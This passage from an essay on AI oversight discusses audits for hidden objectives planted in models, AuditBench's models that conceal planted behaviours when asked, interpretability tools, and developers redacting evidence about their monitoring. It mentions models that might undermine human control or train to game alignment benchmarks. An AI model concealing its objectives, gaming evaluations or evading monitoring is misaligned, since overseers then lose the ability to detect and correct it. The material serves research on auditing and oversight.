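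This result favours deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and three teams succeeded, the team with the least access would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of internal tools, because the successful teams could search the training data as well. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, data searches and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour.

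Anthropic researchers later gave the same problem to an automated investigator. It found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. If attempts were independent, a set of five would include a correct answer about half the time, but an overseer would still have to recognise which answer was right.

AuditBench, a larger test in 2026, used 56 models with planted behaviours that they did not disclose when asked. Its automated investigator did best with tools that only prompted a model and analysed its answers. Tools that examined a model's internals helped in some cases. But some tools that produced useful evidence when researchers tested them alone did not improve the investigator's results, so finding a signal inside a network helps only if the overseer can use it.

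None of these tools required the network to be modular. Investigators can search training data or question a model without assuming anything about its internal structure. A sparse autoencoder works only if something related to the objective appears as a recognisable direction, but investigators only need to read that direction, not remove it cleanly. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that a classifier could identify academic subjects from a network's activations even though the network had no detachable part for each subject. Less interference between features might still make such directions easier to read, but none of the audits tested this.

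### What developers publish

No known audit or risk report compares equally capable models that differ in how modular they are. The evidence can therefore show that oversight works without anyone identifying modules, but not whether modularity improves oversight even when nobody has identified the modules.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether increasingly capable models might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

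Developers also control much of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

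In another case, Anthropic did use its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. Methods for understanding a network's internals might also help competitors build better models, so companies may rely on evidence from such methods more than their public reports suggest.
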